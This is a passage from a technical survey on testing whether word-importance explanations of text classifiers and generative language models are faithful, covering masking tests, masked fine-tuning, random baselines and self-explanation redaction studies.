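They reply that this success is to be expected. Leave-one-out needs a model that can process masked text, and on an ordinary classifier its scores may reflect how unusual the mask is as input. Masked fine-tuning removes that source of error from both the explanation and the test. This is a good answer if the goal is to find which words the model needs, because masking a word tests that directly. But leave-one-out may not also be best at predicting what happens when someone replaces a word with a synonym.

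The test also doesn't seem to simply reward masking, because if it did, both the signed and absolute forms of leave-one-out should have won. The signed form has a large advantage, but the absolute form was the best absolute measure on only about half of the datasets. On medical records about anaemia, absolute leave-one-out scored 49.2% and the plain gradient 62.1%.

The claim that masked fine-tuning makes importance measures more faithful is harder to defend. Showing this would require comparing a measure on models with and without this training. Madsen and colleagues made no such comparison because they consider the masking test invalid on models without it. That is consistent, but it means the claim rests on the theoretical argument and the imperfect comparison with Recursive ROAR. The experiments do show that signed leave-one-out works well on models with masked fine-tuning.

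### Searching for the explanation with the best score

Unlike leave-one-out, the beam search in the table optimises the test score directly. Madsen and colleagues took the method from Zhou and Shah and kept the ten most promising partial orders at each step. For a text of T tokens, this takes up to about 10 × T² forward passes, or 100,000 for 100 tokens, compared with 101 for leave-one-out. On bAbI-2, the search took almost 21 hours with the smaller model, while leave-one-out took 39 minutes. Four datasets had texts too long for the search.

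The search reached 187.3% by trying masks and keeping the most harmful ones, so the score is not independent evidence for the explanation. The harm is still real, and it is less likely to be an artifact of the mask token when the model has been trained on masked text. The score also shows how much room for improvement a method that uses less compute has.

Even so, signed leave-one-out beat beam search on BoolQ, by 323.1% to 261.4%, and narrowly on CoLA, a dataset about whether sentences are grammatical. Madsen and colleagues explain that the search is approximate and would need an unlimited number of partial orders to be sure of finding the best one. It may also have lost because it is designed to lower the model's confidence, while RACU on these datasets depends only on which label the model outputs.

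Hase and colleagues search for a set of words instead of an order. The set has a fixed maximum size, and the search may use about 1,000 forward and backward passes. Their most successful method, parallel local search, runs ten searches side by side. Each starts with a random set of words, then repeatedly tries a similar, untested set and moves to it only if the score improves. Another method, ordered search, uses a quarter of its passes to compute LIME scores and then tests the sets that rank highest by those scores.

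These are the comprehensiveness scores on models with counterfactual training, where higher is better:

| Dataset | LIME | Random search | Ordered search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BoolQ | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| FEVER | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| MultiRC | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

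SNLI sentences are short, so even random guesses come close to the best set. On the longer texts of BoolQ, parallel local search does clearly better. LIME did slightly better on MultiRC, even though it wasn't optimising this score.

Hase and colleagues recommend parallel local search only with counterfactual training. On an ordinary classifier, a more powerful search would also be better at exploiting strange inputs.

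### How the training changes the model

An ordinary classifier might rely on "great" alone, but one that often sees "great" masked during training has to learn that "liked" also indicates a positive review. Training with masks can therefore make a model use more of the text. As a result, explanations of a classifier fine-tuned on masked text may not apply to the original classifier.

Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem because they intend the prepared model to be the one people use. Preparation changes the model, but the model they test is the same one they deploy. They admit that this is a serious restriction, because developers have to plan for it in advance. The approach doesn't help an outside auditor who receives a finished classifier. They respond that the law increasingly requires developers to consider explanations before deployment anyway.

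Hase and colleagues tested models with and without the extra training. On BoolQ, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36 with the training, and that of parallel local search fell from 0.73 to 0.48. The scores may have fallen because the masks were no longer unfamiliar, which they think inflates the scores of ordinary models. But a model that has learned to use the remaining words would also lose less confidence when the important ones are missing, and the two causes can't be distinguished using these scores.

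Integrated gradients, by contrast, improved on one score, sufficiency, where lower is better. The score fell on all five datasets in the main results, for example from 0.44 to 0.33 on SNLI. This version of the method started from the mask token's embedding, which may be a better starting point in a model trained to accept masked text. However, Edin and colleagues showed that raw scores from different models aren't directly comparable, so the drop is only weak evidence that the explanations became more faithful.

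Hase and colleagues warn against preferring ordinary models on the grounds that they look easier to explain. They also concede that their training method isn't guaranteed to remove the influence of a model's random starting point.

### Testing on a prepared copy

An auditor who can't change the deployed model could test a copy of it instead. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy on randomly masked inputs and run the masking test on it. The same copy works for all importance measures, and the random masks don't leak the label.

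They also limit how much the test removes. If the text has T tokens and the explanation highlights s of them, the test removes a random selection of the highlighted tokens:

number removed = min(α · s, β · T)

Here α is the share of highlighted tokens the tester wants to remove, and β is the largest share of a text that was masked in the copy's training. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, 40 of them highlighted, and the tester sets α to 50% and β is 10%. The test would remove 20 tokens, but β limits it to 10. It selects these 10 at random from the 40 highlighted tokens, repeats the selection several times, and averages the loss of accuracy.

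This design can also indicate how many tokens matter. Suppose 20 tokens in the text are equally important, the rest are irrelevant, and the explanation ranks them correctly. If it highlights 20 tokens, all 10 that the test removes are important. If it highlights 40, only five of the 10 are important on average, so the score falls. Zheng and colleagues proved that under idealised assumptions like these, the score rises until the highlights cover the most influential group of tokens and eventually declines as the highlights extend beyond that group.

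The disadvantage is that the test again measures a different model from the one in use. The copy starts from the original's parameters, so it should be closer to the original than a classifier retrained from scratch, but it too may have learned to use words that the original ignores.

To evaluate F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took reasonable explanations and replaced between 0% and 100% of each with random noise. A good test should rate the noisier versions lower. For small photographs explained with GradCAM, a common heatmap method, they removed the most important pixels and measured the rank correlation between the amount of noise and each test's scores. A perfect test would have a correlation of −1. F-Fidelity's was −0.60, while the ordinary test's was 0.81 and ROAR's was 0.99, so the last two tended to rate noisier explanations higher.

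For text, however, F-Fidelity had no advantage. With a recurrent network on SST-2 and BoolQ, the ordinary test ordered the explanations almost perfectly at nearly every level of removal. Zheng and colleagues conclude that simpler tests are preferable for many language tasks. They suggest first masking random portions of the input and checking how quickly accuracy falls. If it falls slowly, the extra training is probably unnecessary.

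A test can rank explanations correctly even if masks distort the size of the scores, so this result need not contradict the evidence that masked text is unfamiliar to RoBERTa classifiers. The order was also fairly easy to find because the noise levels were 20 percentage points apart. The result is a good reason to use the ordinary test to identify a clearly bad explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the test can choose between two good ones or measure how much better one is.

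### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which Madsen co-wrote and which appeared in August 2026, makes training on masked text part of the definition of faithfulness. Its two conditions for a faithful explanation are validity, meaning that the training covered the kind of change being tested, and agreement, meaning that the scores predict the effect of that change:

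|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

Δ is the actual change in the logit, Δ̂ is the change the scores predict, and ξ is the largest error the user will accept.

Agreement is stricter than the usual masking test, in which masking the tokens an explanation ranks highest only has to do more harm than masking random tokens. For example, the classifier that treats "not bad" as mild praise has a logit of 1.5 for the whole phrase, −2.0 for "bad" alone, and 0 for "not" alone or for neither word. Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 3.5 and "bad" a score of 1.5. These scores exactly predict the effect of masking either word alone. Their sum predicts that masking both will lower the logit by 5.0, but it actually falls by 1.5. The scores are therefore faithful for masking single words but not for masking pairs, unless the user accepts an error of 3.5.

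Validity is a condition on the training, so meeting it doesn't show that the model learned to handle masks well. The paper says masked fine-tuning meets this condition for classifiers, and it extends the idea to pretraining. Its generative model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked tokens. The training divides each text into blocks and draws a separate masking rate for each block, again between 0% and 100%.

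To explain Steerling-8B's outputs, the paper uses integrated gradients with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the actual token are states the model was trained on, though the paper describes the whole path this way. Like other models, Steerling-8B was not trained on blends of masks and words, such as a vector halfway between the mask and "superb". Masking a token in Steerling-8B therefore meets the validity condition, but integrated gradients still depends partly on inputs that the training did not cover. Researchers could test how much this matters by masking the tokens and comparing the actual changes in the logit with those the scores predicted.

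## Masking tests on generative language models

Unlike Steerling-8B, most generative models never learned to use a mask token. To test an explanation of a chatbot's answer, researchers need another way to remove words from the prompt. They also have to decide what to measure when the output is text rather than one of a few classes.

### What changes when a model writes text

Researchers can still use a generative model as a classifier. For example, they can ask it whether a review is positive or negative, then compare the probabilities it assigns to "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The result works like a classifier's confidence, so the main difficulty is that the model has no mask token.

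An improvised mask can make the test unreliable. Basu and Chakraborty, in *ICE* (March 2026), kept the words that attention ranked highest, removed the rest, and compared the result with that of keeping random words. On GPT-2, the top-ranked words beat the random ones 60% of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 13% of the time when a marker for padding or unknown words replaced them. An uninformative explanation would win about half the time, so the markers must have distorted the comparison.

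Deleting a token avoids inserting a strange marker but shifts the words that follow. Deleting "dull" from "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" moves the last five words one place to the left and breaks the grammar, so the input is still unlike typical training text.

Longer answers raise the question of what to measure. A generative model assigns a probability to each token of its answer, given the prompt x and the tokens it has already written. The log-probability of the whole answer y is the sum

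log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Nguyen gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Suppose each French word has a probability of 0.9, and removing "black" lowers the probability of "noir" to 0.1 without affecting the others. The log-probability of the answer falls by 2.2, an average of 0.55 per word. In a 100-word answer, the same fall would average only 0.022 per word, so a test that averages over a long answer can miss a prompt word that determined one important token.

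In the formula, the model's own earlier words are also part of its input. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to short answers from OLMoE-1B-7B and scored those words too. They received 29% of the total importance, compared with 25% for the user's question. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens.

This can lead someone investigating an invented fact in a summary to wrongly rule out the source document's influence. The document may have led the model to the topic even when the highest scores fall on the summary's own preceding words, because those scores explain only why one word followed another. When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed and scored only the prompt, the importance ranking of the prompt tokens also changed, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.63.

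Nguyen's rule for testing is to remove only tokens that the explanation was allowed to score, then recompute the probability of the original answer. Letting the model write a new answer would measure something else. In tests that followed this rule, removing tokens in the order given by integrated gradients lowered the probability more than removing them in random order for 91% of the output tokens.

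The explanations passed this test even though they lacked completeness, meaning their scores did not add up to the change in output. On OLMoE, the median gap was still 47% of that change after 200 steps. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the chosen subnetworks can change abruptly along the path from the baseline. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with the test results (−0.26 for deletion), so it would have been a poor reason to reject the rankings.

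### Substitutes for the mask token

Researchers mainly use four substitutes. The table shows what each does if a test removes "superb" from the toy sentence:

| Method | Effect on "superb" | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The sentence ends at "the acting is" | Shifts later words and breaks the grammar |
| Words from other texts | An unrelated word, such as "Tuesday", takes its place | The new word can carry evidence of its own |
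| Blocked attention | The word stays, but no other position can use it | Requires access to the model's internals |
| Partial masking | Its embedding becomes zero with a probability set by its importance score | Zero vectors are unfamiliar to the model |

Blocking attention to token i means setting its score sᵢ to a very large negative number, which makes exp(sᵢ), and so the token's weight, practically 0. The other weights grow in proportion so that they still sum to 1. For example, if three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first leaves the others with 0.6 and 0.4.

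An importance measure called AtMan alters attention in a similar way and records how the output changes. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, compared it with other measures on Llama 3.1 8B, using 350 questions about short passages. They removed tokens in two separate runs, one starting with the most important and the other with the least important, and measured how closely the model's answers still resembled the originals. A good ranking should produce a large difference in resemblance between the two runs. The difference was 0.055 for AtMan, −0.006 for random scores and 0.323 for AttnLRP, which traces the output back through the layers with fixed rules.

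AtMan's ranking was thus barely better than a random one at predicting the effect of removing words. This may be because suppressing attention to a word has different effects from removing it, or because Lan and colleagues had to adapt AtMan's code to the Llama model.

Some recent tests still use padding. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests explanations of models that answer questions about images, replaces words in the question with the padding token. The GPT-2 result is a reason to compare such a test with one that deletes the words, though padding may affect a newer model differently. *Tracing the Evidence* also saves computation by removing tokens in at most 20 groups of similar size. A prompt with 500 tokens then needs 21 forward passes instead of 501, but the test can't show whether the explanation ordered the tokens correctly within a group.

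### How ICE compares highlights with random words

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven generative models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They used 500 English texts for each of four tasks, which covered short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), pairs of sentences (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). They computed importance scores from gradients and from attention, averaged over all layers and heads.

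For every text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and removed the other 80%. This makes it a test of sufficiency, not comprehensiveness. They measured how much of the prediction survived:

share retained = (s(highlights) − s(empty)) / (s(full text) − s(empty))

Here s is the model's score for its prediction, and s(empty) is that score when the prompt contains the instructions but no text. Subtracting s(empty) corrects for the model's bias toward one label regardless of the text.

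In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive". With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. The two words therefore preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the increase over the no-text score.

For comparison, Basu and Chakraborty repeated the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size. If the highlights beat 46 of them, the win rate is 92%. They also calculate a p-value:

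p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (50 + 1)

In the example, p = 5/51, or about 0.10, so even a 92% win rate on one review could be luck. The averages over 500 texts are much stronger evidence.

Two importance measures, seven models and four tasks gave 56 settings for deletion. In 18 of them, the average win rate was below 50%, so the explanations did worse than random words. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients. Half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty's confidence intervals mostly extend about four or five points either way, so many of these explanations, though no better than random words, may not be worse.

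On Llama 3.1, the gradient gave the highest score in the "gorgeous" film review to "a", and the explanation lost to every random set. Yet the gradient's win rate for the same model on e-SNLI was 97.2%, the highest in the study. A developer who tested it only on e-SNLI's sentence pairs would not have learned that it could fail on film reviews.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. GPT-2's attention highlights on SST-2 had a win rate of 72.7% with a standard prompt and 43.4% with a minimal one. However, GPT-2 classified only 52% of the reviews correctly with the standard prompt and 59% with the minimal one, where guessing would give 50%, so it may not have had a stable method for an explanation to describe.

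Resemblance to human highlights did not predict the win rate. On e-SNLI, the correlation between the two was between -0.04 and 0.04 for each of three models, with roughly 350 to 490 texts per comparison. Basu and Chakraborty estimate that a study of this size would usually detect a correlation of 0.14, so a smaller one could have gone undetected.

Some methods are supported only by evidence that they highlight sensible words. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026), for example, ranks tokens using patterns in a model's internal activity. It evaluates the ranking by its overlap with words that another model, GPT-4.1, marked as important for the correct label. Human annotators broadly agreed with GPT-4.1, which supports the plausibility of the method's explanations but is weak evidence that they are faithful, meaning that they identify the tokens the model relied on.

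For larger models, Basu and Chakraborty removed sentences instead of tokens, taking steps out of the models' written reasoning. This requires no access to a model's internals, so it works on closed models. Across ten models and six tasks, they compared raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores with win rates against random steps. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a seemingly excellent comprehensiveness score of 0.86 on SST-2, but a win rate of only 20%. Removing almost any step harmed the answer, so the high score wasn't evidence that the explanation had found the most important steps.

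Results for sentences don't hold for tokens. On 50 mathematics problems, removing highlighted sentences from DeepSeek-R1-7B's reasoning had a win rate of 80%, compared with 13% for removing highlighted tokens.

### When two replacement methods disagree

Basu and Chakraborty repeated the whole comparison, this time replacing the unhighlighted tokens with tokens from other texts in the dataset. They excluded words that obviously indicate a label. In the film example, the model received "gorgeous a seductive an", and its score fell to 0.61. The share retained fell to 39% and the win rate to 68%.

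These are some of the average win rates for attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Words from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, IMDB | 94.9% | 96.3% |

The paper counts a win rate above 55% as positive evidence for an explanation. Changing the replacement method moved the result across that threshold in 5 of the 28 attention settings. In three of the five, the win rate changed by only six to eight points. The changes were much larger in the other two, Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI and Llama 3.1 on IMDB.

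On short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in two thirds of cases, though the median difference was only 1.7 points. On the long IMDB reviews, replacing words with ones from other texts gave most models a higher win rate than deletion did. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting 80% of a long review damages the input badly, while replacement keeps its length.

Like the substitute words that Hase and colleagues tested, words from other texts can add new evidence. In the toy sentiment model, "superb" alone gives a logit of 2.0 and a confidence of 88%. If a filler word has a weight of −1.5, confidence falls to 62%, even though "superb" is still the right word to highlight. Basu and Chakraborty found that 3.7% of 490 altered texts contained words that indicated a label, and that these had little effect on win rates. But their filter didn't cover topic words in AG News, and an e-SNLI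 label depends on how two sentences relate, so even neutral words can change it.

On Llama 3.2, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with filler words. Random noise from the fillers could account for most of this fall, since it would pull a win rate towards 50%. However, the gradient's win rate on the same task was 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with filler words, so the fillers did not hide all the evidence. The words that attention selected seem to have been enough on their own but not among unrelated words.

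If faithfulness means accuracy about how the model processed the original text, then the choice between deleting and replacing words affects only the measurement of faithfulness, because the model had already produced its output before anyone changed the text. Under this definition, Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that faithfulness itself depends on the replacement method can't be right.

Their conclusion makes more sense if an explanation is a prediction about what happens when the input changes. It could predict that the highlighted words are enough when the other words are deleted, or that they are enough when the other words are replaced with different ones. For Llama 3.2, the evidence supports only the first prediction. Highlighting rarely comes with either prediction, so the person running the test has to choose. Deletion is more relevant to someone who wants to shorten prompts, and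 replacement is more relevant to someone worried about irrelevant text in the prompt.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two methods and treating the results as "informative bounds". Agreement between methods makes a result more convincing, as with Qwen on e-SNLI. But when two methods disagree, the right answer may not lie between their results, because both produce unfamiliar text and could err in the same direction.

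### Partial masking and a flaw in its scores

Keeping or removing the top 20% of tokens treats the most important token and the last one above the cutoff alike. Partial masking instead uses each token's score as the probability of keeping its embedding. A token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding, which is otherwise replaced with zeros. Some versions zero a matching share of each vector instead, which would be 20% for this token. The test repeats the random masking and averages the results.

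The two standard scores, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after the change. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap:

D(p, p′) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)² )

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero. D_keep is the distance when each token is kept with a probability equal to its importance score, and D_remove is the distance when each token is removed with that probability. Higher values are better for both metrics.

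Huang and Chan pointed out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (January 2026) that these scores also depend on the average size of the importance scores. If a review has 100 tokens and one method's importance scores average 0.1, the sufficiency test keeps about 10 tokens. If another method's average 0.4, the test keeps about 40, and the prediction is likely to stay the same. Soft-NC removes more tokens when the importance scores are higher, which again favours the second method.

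They measured the effect on IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Value Zeroing, in the table below, measures the effect of zeroing a token's internal representation, and Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own combination of gradients and attention:

| Importance measure | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
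| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every established method in the table because they kept about four times as many words or more.

The correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises each score to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average π:

(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.01 average 0.39. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.55. The order of the tokens doesn't change. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

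These are the corrected scores, averaged over three classification tasks and two writing tasks, for Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters:

| Importance measure | 8B, Soft-NS | 8B, Soft-NC | 70B, Soft-NS | 70B, Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.601 | 0.366 |
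| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.593 | 0.420 |

All the methods now beat random scores on average Soft-NS, for both Llama models and Mistral 7B. The Soft-NC results are much less clear. Attention scores slightly below random on the smaller Llama model and well above it on the larger one, while integrated gradients shows the opposite pattern.

Grad-ELLM has the highest average Soft-NC on all three models, but its lead on the smaller Llama model comes entirely from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Some Soft-NC scores on BoolQ exceed 2 because partly zeroed prompts changed the output more than fully zeroed ones did. Without BoolQ, that model's average scores would be 0.57 for attention, 0.55 for Grad-ELLM and 0.50 for random scores.

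The averages also hide poor results for the top-ranked words. Huang and Chan found that the methods beat random scores only when π was above 0.5. On SST-2 with the smaller Llama model, most methods had an advantage in Soft-NS only when roughly 50% to 65% of the words were kept. People who read highlights usually look at a few of the strongest, where the test found no advantage. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order or the model needs more context to do the task at all. *ICE* kept only 20% of the tokens and also reported results near chance for Llama 3.1 on SST-2, with win rates of 53.2% for attention and 46.0% for the gradient under deletion.

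Removing words can also change the model's attention weights, so Huang and Chan ran a second version of the test with the weights fixed at their values for the full prompt. Any change in output then comes from the missing content. Several methods consistently beat attention in this version, which suggests that some words with high attention contribute little content to the output.

The flaw affects earlier comparisons. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) used the uncorrected scores on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On prompts about facts, two attention-based methods scored slightly below random on average. The bias alone could produce this result if attention gave most words scores close to zero, so it isn't good evidence that attention picks the wrong words. The paper's own method scored highest by far, but only a rerun with equal numbers of words would show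 how much of that lead remains. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (April 2026) still uses the two scores but adds ordinary deletion tests, which avoid the bias because they depend only on how the tokens are ranked.

### Asking a model which words mattered

Chatbots can also name the words they consider important, and nobody needs access to their internals to check the answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, did this with five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The test has four steps:

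1. Ask the model to classify a text, and discard the text if the answer is wrong.
2. Ask for the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined".
3. Replace each of those words with the word "REDACTED" in brackets.
4. Start a new conversation, so that the earlier answers can't influence the model, and ask it to classify the redacted text.

The model can answer "unknown" when asked to classify the masked text. If the listed words were necessary, it should no longer be able to classify the text without them. Madsen and colleagues added the "unknown" option because earlier researchers who asked ChatGPT for numerical confidence got poorly calibrated numbers, as well as refusals to choose a label when information was missing.

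The results depended on the model and the task. Llama 2 70B listed words faithfully for sentence pairs and for simple artificial stories, but not for film reviews. Mistral 7B did far better on film reviews than any other model, including ones ten times its size. Changing the wording of the prompts made little difference to Llama 2 70B. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not generally trust such explanations.

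A variant in which the model redacted the text itself gave similar results. Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the redaction marker caused no problems, because text a model writes should resemble the text it was trained on. This is weak evidence, since both variants use the same marker and a model can write text unlike anything in its training data.

The test also lacks a random baseline. A model that answers "unknown" whenever several words are redacted would pass with any list of words, and a model that lists half the text would pass easily. Redacting an equal number of random words would reveal both problems. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a different prompt might have produced a better list. A model can also pass without any insight into its own processing. If it classifies reviews as people do and imitates the way people pick important words, the words it lists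 will match the ones its classification depends on.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (December 2025) ran a stricter version in which the model could name only one word, described in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They used two Tulu-2 models, which are based on Llama 2, and counted an explanation as faithful if redacting the word changed the prediction. This happened for 12% to 25% of explanations, depending on the task.

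These percentages are low partly because, for many texts, no single word can change the prediction. Doi and colleagues also redacted each word in turn to find the most influential one. On 1,000 tweets, redacting that word changed the smaller model's prediction 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the word the model named. The model was therefore poor at identifying the decisive word, but even perfect answers would have scored only about 34%.

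The researchers then trained the models on the words found this way. For the smaller model, the share of faithful explanations rose from 12% to 30% on tweets and from 20% to 46% on sentence pairs, but fell from 25% to 20% on news topics. Training on the correct task labels did not produce similar gains. The models may have learned something about their own decisions, or only which kinds of words usually change a prediction. Either would help a user find influential words, but knowing only the usual kinds of words could fail on a text where the model relies on something unusual.

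In September 2026, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tested newer and larger models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, to edit a text just enough to reverse their own prediction. Each doubling in size was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in the share of edits that worked.

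This is encouraging, but rewriting is an easier test than redaction. Changing "superb" to "terrible" will reverse the prediction of almost any competent sentiment classifier, even one that relied on "acting" in the original. Larger models may do better partly because they are better at the task. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that explanations became more plausible but less faithful when they asked a model to identify its reasons before editing. The edits overlapped more with human highlights but succeeded less often.

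*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges models' explanations by whether they help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and finds that they do. This is a reasonable standard for a user who wants to know what a model will do next, but it doesn't require the explanation to name the right words, since a general description of the model's habits could help just as much. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for models' explanations, partly because asking for an explanation can change the decision. That objection is weaker against the redaction tests, which ask only for a classification.
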